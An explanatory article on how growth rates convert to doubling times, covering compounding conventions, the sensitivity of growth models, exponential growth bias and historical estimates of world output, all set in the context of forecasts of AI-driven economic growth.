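# Doubling times and compound growth in arguments about transformative AI

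## How is a growth rate turned into a doubling time?

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to compare how fast the world economy grew in different periods, and to describe how fast output might grow if machines could do most human work. Much of the debate draws on a comparison in Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. At exactly 3% a year, it would double in 23 years. At 30% a year, which Davidson calls "explosive" growth, it would double in 2.6 years. Ten thousand years ago, one doubling took around 3,000 years, though this estimate is very uncertain.

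### What grows

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Davidson also writes it as the world's population times average income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people on the same incomes, or because the same number of people earn twice as much. The two growth factors multiply, so if population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, total output grows by 1.01 × 1.02 − 1 = 3.02%. At those rates, output doubles in 23 years and average income in 35, so two writers can give different doubling times for the same world economy.

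The growth rate also has to exclude inflation. Nominal growth measures output at each year's prices, so rising prices alone can produce it. Real growth holds prices fixed. In its October forecast for 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted real world growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.7%, according to ABC News in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Nominal growth would then be roughly 1.031 × 1.047 − 1 = 7.9%. At those rates, nominal world output would double in about nine years, while real output would grow by only about a third. Arguments about long-run growth use real gross world product unless they state otherwise.

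Even real global growth depends on how statisticians weight each country. In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected growth of 3.1% for 2026 with countries weighted by purchasing power, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, and 2.6% at market exchange rates. The first figure is higher because poorer countries are growing faster and purchasing-power weights give them a larger share of world output. Output doubles in 22.7 years at 3.1% growth and in 27.0 years at 2.6%. Davidson's estimate that the modern economy doubles every 20 to 30 years includes both.

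Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra gave a numerical definition: AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP) to about 20–30% a year, which means GWP doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years. AI might transform politics, war or daily life without raising growth that much, in which case it would meet the first definition but not Cotra's.

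### The formula and its inverse

If output starts at 1 and grows by a fraction g each year (0.03 for 3%), it is 1 + g after one year. The second year's growth applies to the first year's growth too, so output is (1 + g)² after two years and (1 + g)^T after T years. This growth on top of earlier growth is called compounding. Without it, an economy that added 3% of its starting size every year would take about 33 years to double.

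To find the doubling time, set (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides, which brings T down from the exponent: T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2. Hence

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

with ln 2 at about 0.693. For 3% the sum is 0.693 / 0.02956 = 23.4 years, and for 30% it is 0.693 / 0.2624 = 2.64 years. The starting size has dropped out, so the formula works equally well for a village and for the world.

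Solving the same equation for g gives the rate that goes with a known doubling time:

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

A doubling in 3,000 years comes to 0.023% a year. T must be in years to give a yearly rate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make the conversion for the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete, which by their figures doubles every seven months. Seven months is 7/12 of a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/7), or 3.28. Subtracting 1 for the original amount gives growth of 228% a year. Six years contain a little over ten such doublings, a factor of about 1,250. O'Neill and colleagues round these results to "over 200%" and "over 1000 times".

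| Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | Growth factor over 10 years | Growth factor over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 69.7 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.22 | 7.24 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.34 | 19.2 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 | 132 |
| 10% | 7.27 | 2.59 | 13,800 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 13.8 | 248 billion |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | 1.27 × 10^30 |

A growth factor of 1.34 means that output ends 34% larger. The bottom entry in the last column is reason enough to treat a 30% growth rate as describing some years rather than a whole century.

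### Compounding conventions and the rules of 70 and 72

Official growth figures compare one year's output with the previous year's, so they give an annual rate, g. Growth models often use a continuous rate, k, which treats growth as happening at every instant, so after t years output is e^(kt) times its starting value, where e is about 2.718. The two rates describe the same growth when k = ln(1 + g), and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. The difference between them is small at low rates, since 3% a year is 2.96% continuous, but it matters at high rates. An annual 30% equals a continuous 26.2%, while a continuous 30% compounds to 35% over a year and doubles output in 2.31 years.

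Multiplying a continuous growth rate by ten also divides the doubling time by exactly ten, but this is only approximately true of annual rates. Going from 3% to 30% annual growth shortens the doubling time by a factor of 8.9. Davidson describes 30% growth as ten years of present-day growth in one year, but ten years at 3% compound to 34.4%. The approximation is harmless for Davidson's purpose, but applying it over several decades produces a large error.

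For mental arithmetic, people divide 70 or 72 by the annual percentage growth rate to estimate the doubling time in years. At 3% this gives 23.3 or 24 years, close to the true 23.4, but at 30% it gives 2.33 or 2.4 years, and the true figure is 2.64. The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal. When g is small, ln(1 + g) is close to g − g²/2, which makes the doubling time about 69.3 divided by the percentage rate, plus a third of a year. That extra third of a year is negligible when the doubling time is 23 years but a large part of the answer when it is near 2.3. The rules of 70 and 72 allow for it by using a number slightly above 69.3, but any fixed number is right at only one rate, which is about 2% for 70 and about 8% for 72. The correct number rises to 79 at 30% growth and 100 at 100% growth.

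An error of three or four months in the doubling time compounds. Output growing at 30% a year grows 13.8-fold in a decade, but it would grow 19.5-fold if it doubled every 2.33 years.

### Rates from totals and from dates

Forecasters often give a total over several years instead of a yearly rate. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, for example, refers to a gain over ten years. A total gain G over n years is equivalent to an annual rate of g = (1 + G)^(1/n) − 1. For the Goldman Sachs figure this is 0.68% a year, slightly less than the 0.7% found by dividing 7% by ten. Division is good enough for small totals. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% over ten years as 0.07% a year, and an IMF estimate for Europe of 1% over five years as 0.2% a year. Using the formula would change neither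 figure at that precision. For large totals, division overstates the rate. An economy that doubles in ten years has grown by 7.2% a year, while division gives 10%.

All three of these forecasts are of growth beyond what would have happened without AI. Putting 0.68% alone into the doubling formula gives 102 years, but this leaves out the baseline growth. With a baseline of 3%, the combined rate is 1.03 × 1.0068 − 1, or 3.7%, which gives a doubling time of 19 years if the boost lasts that long.

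Historical work usually starts from two dated observations. The doubling time is then

T = years / log₂(ratio)

where the ratio is the later value over the earlier one and log₂ counts the doublings in it. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so if it took 60 years, each took 20. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, supply a less tidy case from graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. In 2007 a $349 chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second), and in 2024 a $299 chip delivered 15.1. Performance per dollar rose about 59-fold in 17 years. That is 5.9 doublings, or one every 2.9 years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues put the average price decline at 24% a year, which matches the continuous rate. With annual compounding, the price of a given amount of computing fell by 21% a year, and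 the computing that a dollar buys rose by 27% a year.

A growth rate calculated from two dates is an average. When growth varies from year to year, the correct average is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the yearly growth factors together and taking the nth root for n years. If output rises by 50% one year and falls by 50% the next, the ordinary average is zero, but output ends at 75% of its starting level. The geometric mean is a fall of 13.4% a year, which matches that result. The same correction applies to a sudden boom: nine years of growth at 3% followed by one at 30% average 5.4% a year, not the 5.7% given by the ordinary average.

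An average growth rate between two dates doesn't show how growth varied between them. An economy that grows by 1% a year for fifty years and then by 5% for fifty more ends the century 18.9 times larger, almost the same as under steady growth of 3%. The formula gives a doubling time of 23.6 years for the whole century, but the doubling time was 70 years in the first half and 14 in the second. Estimates of ancient output are often centuries apart, so this problem is severe for doubling times derived from them.

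### Level effects and growth effects

A technology that raises growth for a while may leave the long-run rate unchanged. Economists call it a level effect when output rises by some proportion and growth then returns to its old rate, and a growth effect when the rate changes permanently. Goldman Sachs' 7% would be a level effect if nothing more followed it. An economy growing at 3% that gained an extra 7% in its first ten years would complete its first doubling in 21.2 years instead of 23.4. Every later doubling would again take 23.4 years, so the economy would stay 2.3 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

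Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, illustrate the level and growth effects of AI with one example for the United States. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and their work is 60% of the economy, the level effect raises output by 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, which they assume takes ten years. The growth effect comes from researchers and managers also innovating faster, for which the example adds one percentage point to baseline growth of 1.5% a year. After twenty years the baseline economy is 35% larger (the paper gives 33%, a compounding error), compared with 59% larger with the level effect and 93% with both effects. From then on, output still doubles every 47 years with only the level effect, but every 28 years if the extra point of growth continues. On its own, the extra point takes about 17 years to raise output by as much as the one-off 18% gain, and after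 that its lead grows without limit.

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) projects that AI will raise the level of GDP but barely change its long-run growth rate. The calculation multiplies the share of the economy that AI can affect by the cost savings and the rate of adoption. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use it. GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The lasting change in the growth rate is under 0.04 points, and it exists only because the sectors most exposed to AI already grow faster than the rest and come to make up more of the economy. On a growth rate of 2%, an extra 0.04 points would cut the doubling time from 35.0 years to 34.3. Much of this result follows from the method, which leaves out any effect of AI on innovation. Baily,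 Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect the growth effect to come from innovation.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that most innovations raise growth only until everyone has adopted them, but that two kinds raise it for much longer. General purpose technologies spread widely, prompt further inventions and keep improving. "Inventions in the method of invention" make research more productive. The researchers find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. The historical record fits this argument poorly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists the inventions of the past 150 years, including electrification, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many were general purpose technologies, and many made research more productive, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. Perhaps each arrived as the effect of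 earlier ones was wearing off, so growth held steady only because the inventions kept coming. If so, an AI as important as electricity might only keep the doubling time where it is.

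## How much does a small change in the growth rate matter?

The effect of a small change depends on how fast the economy is already growing and on whether we measure doubling time or output. One extra percentage point of growth shortens the doubling time by 35 years in an economy growing at 1% a year, but by only about a month in one growing at 29%. Over a century, the extra point more than doubles final output in both.

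### Effect on the doubling time

Differentiating ln 2 / k, the doubling time at a continuous rate k, gives −ln 2 / k², which measures how fast the doubling time changes as k changes. For an annual rate g the exact derivative is −ln 2 / [(1 + g) × (ln(1 + g))²], but the simpler form stays within 1% of it even at 30% growth:

dT/dg ≈ −ln 2 / g²

Because the formula divides by g², multiplying the growth rate by ten makes the doubling time a hundred times less sensitive to changes in that rate. At 3% growth, the formula gives 0.693 / 0.0009 = 770 years per unit of g. A unit of g is 100 percentage points, so the doubling time falls at a rate of 7.7 years per percentage point of growth. At 30% growth, it falls at a rate of four weeks per point.

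These slopes hold only for small changes. At 1% growth the slope is 69 years per percentage point, but going from 1% to 2% shortens the doubling time by only 35 years, because the curve flattens as growth rises. For larger changes, the doubling time falls by about 69.3 × (q − p) / (p × q) years, where p and q are the old and new rates in percent.

| Change in annual growth | Doubling time before (years) | Doubling time after (years) | Years saved | Output after 100 years, relative to no change |
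|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 69.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 2.68 times |
| 2% to 3% | 35.0 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 2.65 times |
| 9% to 10% | 8.04 | 7.27 | 0.77 | 2.49 times |
| 29% to 30% | 2.72 | 2.64 | 0.08 | 2.16 times |

In proportional terms, the effect is nearly constant. Raising the growth rate by a tenth shortens the doubling time by 9% if the rate goes from 3% to 3.3%, and by 8% if it goes from 30% to 33%.

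The number of years cut from the doubling time is a misleading measure when starting growth rates differ. Suppose AI adds one percentage point of annual growth in two countries, one growing at 1% and the other at 3%. The first country's doubling time falls by 35 years and the second's by six, yet after a decade each is about 10% richer than it would have been. Ratios of growth rates mislead when growth is close to zero. Tripling a rate of 0.1% adds 2% to output after ten years, while tripling a rate of 3% adds 76%. Doubling times in the distant past are also sensitive to small errors because growth was close to zero. Raising the estimated growth rate by 0.01 percentage points would shorten a doubling time of 3,000 years to 2,100, and lowering it by the same amount would lengthen it to 5,300.

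People handle reciprocal scales of this kind badly. In *The MPG Illusion*, Larrick and Soll studied how people value fuel efficiency measured in miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 10-mpg car with a 20-mpg car saves 500 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 mpg saves only 200. Yet the answers of 62% of participants were best explained by their valuing each extra mile per gallon equally, and only 15% were best explained by actual fuel savings. Someone who assumes that each extra percentage point of growth shortens the doubling time by the same number of years makes the same mistake.

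### Effect on the level of output

Over a century, output grows by a factor of 2.7 at 1% annual growth, 7.2 at 2% and 19 at 3%. Each factor is a little less than e (2.718) times the one before, because an extra percentage point of growth over a hundred years adds 1 to the exponent in e^(kt). Over ten years it adds only 0.1, so the final level is about 10% higher. A small change in the growth rate therefore matters more to the level of output the longer the growth lasts.

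A one-point increase in the growth rate adds the most output in absolute terms when growth is already fast, which is also when it shortens the doubling time least. After a century, growing at 2% instead of 1% adds 4.5 times the economy's starting output, while growing at 30% instead of 29% would add 133 billion times that output.

### Averaging over uncertain growth rates

Suppose a forecaster thinks the economy is equally likely to grow at 1% or 30% a year from now on. The average growth rate is 15.5%, at which output doubles in 4.8 years. The doubling times at the two rates are 69.7 and 2.6 years, which average 36 years. After 20 years, output will be either 1.22 or 190 times its present level. The average of those multiples is 95.6, which is equivalent to growing at 25.6% a year and doubling about every three years.

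All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The average growth rate gives expected output one year from now. The average doubling time gives the expected wait until output has doubled, which would matter to someone paying a fixed cost every year until then. Nearly all of that wait comes from the slow scenario. If slow growth were 0.5% instead of 1%, the average wait would rise from 36 years to 71, while the average growth rate would barely change.

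Expected output depends almost entirely on the fast scenario, and increasingly so over time. The steady growth rate that would produce the same expected output is 15.5% over one year, 22.2% over ten, 25.6% over twenty and 29.1% over a century. A forecaster who quotes one of these rates must also give the period.

Someone who values every doubling equally, however rich the world already is, should average the number of doublings. Over 20 years the average is 3.9, or one every 5.1 years, which is equivalent to steady growth of 14.6%. An economy that alternated between years of 1% and 30% growth would actually double about that often. The forecaster, however, expects either 30% growth throughout, with a doubling every 2.6 years, or 1% growth throughout, with a doubling every 70.

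Medians avoid part of the problem. If growth rates of 1%, 3% and 30% are equally likely, the median growth rate is 3% and the median doubling time is 23.4 years, which is the doubling time at 3%. The two medians match because a higher growth rate always means a shorter doubling time, so the same scenario is in the middle for both. But the median doesn't reflect how extreme the other scenarios are, including the one-in-three chance of 30% growth.

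### When a doubling time depends on one parameter

Uncertainty about a model's inputs can matter even more than uncertainty about growth itself. In a passage quoted in arguments about AI, economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes how the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months as one parameter falls from .25 to .241.

The parameter, α̃, is human labour's share of output, though out of context it looks like a measure of diminishing returns. The example moves a little under one percent of output from human workers to computers. In the model, output depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. In Hanson's main version, which fixes the rates at which technology improves and computers get cheaper, the same change shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

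The dramatic result comes from a variation with learning by doing, in which technology improves with experience of production and computers get cheaper as people make more of them. Steady growth is then

growth = α̃ × n / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

where n is population growth (1.5% a year), β is the share of other capital (.5) and γ̃ is the share of computers (.02 at first). The strength of learning is φ for technology in general and ψ for computers. Hanson chose both so that the model starts with a 16-year doubling time and computer prices that halve every two years.

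The terms subtracted from 1 measure feedback. Higher output pays for more capital, adds to experience and makes computers cheaper, and each of these raises output again. At the start, each 1% of growth leads to about 0.913% more in this way. This leaves a denominator of 0.087, and dividing by it multiplies the small contribution from population growth by 11.5. Computers have a large effect because their number grows about nine times as fast as output, so each hundredth of output that moves to them raises the feedback by about 0.09. Moving 0.009 of output to computers raises the feedback to 0.994 and leaves a denominator of 0.0056, which multiplies the contribution from population growth by 177.

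| Human labour's share (α̃) | Denominator with learning | Doubling time with learning | Doubling time with fixed rates of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| .250 | 0.087 | 16 years | 16 years |
| .245 | 0.042 | 7.9 years | 14.7 years |
| .242 | 0.015 | 2.8 years | 14.0 years |
| .241 | 0.0056 | 13 months | 13.8 years |
| .240 | below zero | no steady growth | 13.6 years |

At .240, each 1% of growth brings more than another 1%, so growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate.

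Hanson's arithmetic is right, but 13 months isn't a usable forecast. The paper rounds φ and ψ to .23 and .89, and those values give 14.6 months. Raising φ from .232 to .24 would eliminate steady growth at α̃ = .241, and nobody can measure the effect of experience on technology that precisely. The formula also gives the rate at which growth would settle, but not how long the economy would take to get there. Hanson offered the example to show how much more dramatic such models can be, then returned to fixed rates of progress to keep the estimates conservative.

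His main model is less fragile, but still sensitive to its assumptions. When machines can do all human work, output doubles every 18 months. If jobs that only humans can do keep a fifth of labour's original share, the doubling time rises to 27 months. Raising the shares of all inputs by 20% instead, while slowing technological progress to keep the starting growth rate the same, cuts the doubling time from 18 months to under six.

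A similar denominator appears in Hanson's (1998) essay on investment, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, where total growth is s × (p − a × n) / (i − a × s). Here s is the fraction of capital used to make more capital, i is the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps, p is the rate at which people discount the future, a is their aversion to risk and n is population growth. (The essay calls the result growth per person, but its 1995 figures fit only total growth.) In those figures, s is 34%, i is 50% and growth is 3.4% a year, so output doubles about every 20 years. If s rose to 48%, growth would be 38% a year and output would double in under two years. With s at 48% but i at 55%, doubling would take about six years, and Hanson calls the choice of 50% for i somewhat arbitrary. Fast growth in this model also requires projects with high enough returns. At s = 48%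 and i = 50%, even the worst investment made would have to return 80% a year, compared with 10% in 1995.

### Exponential growth bias

Most people underestimate compounding, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both laypeople and experts showed this bias for growth rates above 1%, though experts made smaller errors. Paying people for accuracy didn't help. In one question, participants estimated how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is 239%. According to results quoted by Econlib (2009), about 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the true figure. Adding 5% twenty-five times, without compounding, gives 125%, which is within that range, so most participants must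 have guessed even less than simple addition would give.

Converting to a doubling time helps only if the conversion is accurate. A writer at Mother Jones (2009) tried to answer the same question, guessed that 5% growth meant doubling in about 12 years, and arrived at 300%. The correct doubling time at 5% is 14.2 years.

Schonger and Sele (2020, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*) tested whether doubling times reduce the bias. They gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, a scenario in which 974 people had an infectious disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth. The students had to answer without a calculator.

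After 30 days there would be about a million cases. The median guess was 15,000 among students given the growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time. The share who guessed too low was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second. With slower growth (9% a day, or a doubling every eight days), the shares were 65% and 41%. Giving students the doubling time therefore reduced the bias considerably but didn't remove it. Knowing about the bias wasn't enough to remove it either, since most of the students expected the others to guess too low.

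*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) further analyzes the experiment using a model in which people's guesses mix compound growth with simple addition. In this model, the median guesses made from growth rates correspond to a 15% weight on compounding when growth is 9% a day, but less than 1% when it is 26%. People underestimated growth more as it got faster, which suggests that they may judge a forecast of 30% economic growth less accurately than one of 3%.

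The students did worst when asked how many cases a lower growth rate would prevent. Slowing the disease's growth from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. In the first group 94% guessed too low, compared with 87% in the second, but that difference could be due to chance. Other students were asked how much later the country would reach a million cases at the lower rate. The correct answer was 50 days, and the median estimates were 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times. People seem to find it easier to judge when a growing quantity will reach a given size than how large it will be on a given date.

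The numbers in the experiment made doubling times unusually easy to use. Thirty days contain exactly ten three-day doublings, and anyone who knows that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand can easily get from 974 to a million. The improvement in the slower case, with 3.75 doublings, suggests that convenient numbers weren't the whole explanation. But the experiment was about a disease, during the first weeks of a pandemic, and its results may not carry over fully to economies that take decades to double.

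The wording of a question can also change people's forecasts. Research by Peter Haan and colleagues, described in Berlin School of Economics' *The Secret to Predicting Investment Decisions Is in the Question Itself*, found that people were more pessimistic about the stock market when asked for its total change over ten years than when asked for its average annual growth. Their forecasts of the total were also much better predictors of how they invested. A survey that asks for annual growth and converts the answers to ten-year totals may therefore misstate what people expect.

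In two experiments with several hundred Americans, Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner found that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate what AI will be able to do, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. The argument assumes that AI keeps improving exponentially, and someone who doubts this may still understand compounding. Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times, which the university's article values at more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

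## How quickly has the world economy doubled in the past?

World output has doubled about 20 times in the past million years, and six of those doublings have come since 1870. The most recent ran from 2000 to 2019. These counts use the gross world product series in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which combines earlier estimates of population and income.

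The table splits Roodman's series into successive doublings, counting back from 2019. Roodman has figures only for certain dates, some thousands of years apart, and the table assumes steady growth in between. The margins of error come from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use. They cover only population, and HYDE's developers don't say how likely the true figure is to fall within them. The last row is a projection at 2.5% a year, the average growth the World Bank expected for the 2020s up to 2027 in its *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025).

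| Dates | Output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Years to double | Margin of error on population at the start | Source of income figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 885,000–223,000 BCE (three doublings) | 0.07 to 0.56 | 220,000 each | none given | $400 assumed |
| 223,000–65,000 BCE | 0.56 to 1.1 | 158,000 | none given | $400 assumed |
| 65,000–4700 BCE | 1.1 to 2.2 | 60,000 | none given | $400 assumed until 10,000 BCE |
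| 4700–3380 BCE | 2.2 to 4.5 | 1,300 | ±87% | interpolated |
| 3380–2380 BCE | 4.5 to 9 | 1,000 | ±83% | interpolated |
| 2380–1330 BCE | 9 to 18 | 1,100 | ±81% | interpolated |
| 1330–670 BCE | 18 to 36 | 660 | ±78% | interpolated |
| 670–150 BCE | 36 to 72 | 520 | ±77% | interpolated |
| 150 BCE–1060 CE | 72 to 144 | 1,200 | ±75% | Maddison, years 1 and 1000 |
| 1060–1520 | 144 to 288 | 460 | ±44% | Maddison, 1000 and 1500 |
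| 1520–1770 | 288 to 575 | 250 | ±30% | Maddison, four dates from 1500 to 1820 |
| 1770–1871 | 575 to 1,151 | 100 | ±18% | Maddison, 1700, 1820 and 1870 |
| 1871–1904 | 1,151 to 2,301 | 33 | ±8% | Maddison, 1870 and 1913 |
| 1904–1936 | 2,301 to 4,603 | 32 | ±5% | Maddison, 1913 and 1940 |
| 1936–1962 | 4,603 to 9,205 | 26 | ±4% | Maddison, yearly from 1950 |
| 1962–1977 | 9,205 to 18,410 | 15 | ±3% | Maddison, yearly |
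| 1977–2000 | 18,410 to 36,820 | 23 | ±2% | Maddison, yearly |
| 2000–2019 | 36,820 to 73,640 | 19 | ±1% | Maddison, then IMF growth rates |
| 2020s | | 28 at the decade's expected pace | | World Bank |

Doublings have become much shorter over time, but not steadily. The one that began around 150 BCE took longer than any of the four before it, because population barely grew between 200 and 500 CE. The fastest doubling ended in 1977.

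### Where the early figures come from

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so researchers estimate the population and multiply it by a guess at average income. For income, Roodman relies mainly on Angus Maddison, an economist who spent decades reconstructing historical national accounts. Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for more closely spaced dates after that. His estimates are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

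For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. By the year 1, the estimated average was only $467. Over those ten thousand years, population rose 42-fold and income per person rose 17%, so the ancient doublings of output came almost entirely from population growth. Between 2000 and 2019, by contrast, population grew by 25% and income per person by 60%.

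The exact subsistence figure has little effect on doubling times. If it were $800 at every date, output would be twice as large throughout and would double just as often. An error in how income changed over time would affect doubling times. If people in 10,000 BCE lived on $300 and the figure for the year 1 is right, output doubled every 1,660 years on average between those dates, compared with 1,780 years in Roodman's series.

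The other widely used series is by the economist Brad De Long. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), he used population growth to estimate income per person before 1820, where Maddison's figures then began. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed, following Malthus, that income above subsistence allowed population to grow, and applied the same relationship to earlier population figures. It gives an income of about $340 when population is barely growing, and $117 more when it is growing 0.1% a year.

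Roodman objects that De Long took the relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits and applied it to one when those limits still held. De Long's method also fit poorly with the estimates Maddison later published for earlier dates. Maddison estimated that income fell slightly from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. Under De Long's method, it rose from $404 to $494 and then almost levelled off, reaching $512 by 1500. Roodman's own method has a similar weakness because it assumes that income rises and falls with population between Maddison's dates. His estimates therefore show income dropping between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left the surviving Europeans better off.

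De Long's preferred series includes a second adjustment, for new goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics don't measure the benefit of this wider choice. De Long therefore multiplied income growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds two doublings, which cuts the average doubling time between 1800 and 2000 from 34 years to 25. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, arguing that goods also became better and more varied before 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

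Apart from these two series, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found no attempt to estimate world output over the long run with methods close to best practice. The two series are not independent, because both rely on much the same population estimates, many of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Published population histories rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that their authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, and De Long likewise cautions that agreement between the estimates doesn't make them correct. The prehistoric figures are the weakest, and Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) replaced De Long's before fitting a model to the data. De Long reprinted his own paper as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*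 (2014), with a note that it needed updating.

Maddison's numbers remain the basis of current work. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. It extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's research, and then back to the year 1 with Maddison's own growth rates. Joining the series by growth rates rather than levels avoids false jumps between them and preserves the doubling times within each.

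### How errors spread

Suppose output grew an estimated 1.5-fold in 1,000 years. The doubling time is then 1,000 / log₂(1.5), or 1,710 years. If output at the start was 20% higher than estimated, it grew only 1.25-fold and the doubling time was 3,106 years. If it was 20% lower, the doubling time was 1,103 years. If it was 50% higher, the economy didn't grow at all.

The same error distorts the estimated doubling time less when output grew more between the two dates. If output doubled, raising the starting level by 20% lengthens the estimated doubling time by 36%, but if output grew tenfold, it does so by only 9%. The most reliable ancient doubling times therefore cover long periods with several doublings.

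An error in the estimate for one date distorts the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions. If the estimate for the year 1000 is too high, growth looks too fast before that year and too slow after it. The table shows how large this effect can be by comparing Roodman's doubling times with those from De Long's preferred series and from a variant in which De Long held income constant before 1500.

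| Period | Roodman | De Long, preferred | De Long, constant income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 1,630 years | 1,070 years | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 420 years | 680 years | 730 years |
| 1–1500 | 830 years | 900 years | 1,130 years |

All three columns use almost identical populations, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from income. Over the full 1,500 years, Roodman's figure and De Long's preferred one are within a tenth of each other. But in Roodman's series, growth was almost four times as fast after the year 1000 as before it, compared with only 1.6 times as fast in De Long's. The two series would therefore give very different dates for when growth sped up.

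Population estimates can differ far more than these. De Long mentions Kenneth Blaxter, whose figure for around 5000 BCE is eight times everyone else's. Using that figure in Roodman's series would cut the doubling time between 10,000 and 5000 BCE from about 15,000 years to 1,500, and would imply that output shrank over the next three thousand years. Blaxter is an outlier, but HYDE's margins for the period are so wide that output may not have grown at all between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

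Modern statistics are much more accurate, but the choice of dates still matters over short periods. According to World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, world income per person rose 3.0% a year from 2020 to 2024, a rate that would double it in 24 years. Starting from 2022 instead gives a growth rate of 1.9% and a doubling time of 36 years. The first calculation starts at the bottom of the pandemic recession, so it counts the recovery as growth.

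### The modern record

Income per person in the richest countries has grown very steadily. Roodman puts the US average at 1.7% a year since 1820, which doubles income every 41 years. Growth in total US output has slowed more, because annual population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. With income per person growing at 1.7%, output would double in 15 years at the 1820s rate of population growth and in 29 years at the 2010s rate.

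World growth has been less even. It peaked in the 1960s, as these averages from Roodman's series show.

| Period | GWP growth a year | Population growth | Growth in income per person | GWP doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 15.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 14.1 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 18.4 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 22.8 |
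| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 22.7 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 18.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 19.8 |

Population growth has fallen in every decade since the 1960s. Growth in income per person fell too, but recovered after 2000, so the doubling that ended in 2019 was faster than the one before it. Roodman regards growth faster than the leading countries' as mostly catch-up growth, which ends once a country has caught up, as it did in Japan. If income per person kept growing by 2.5% a year, its average between 2000 and 2019, but population stopped growing, GWP would double every 28 years. At the long-run US rate of 1.7%, it would double every 41 years.

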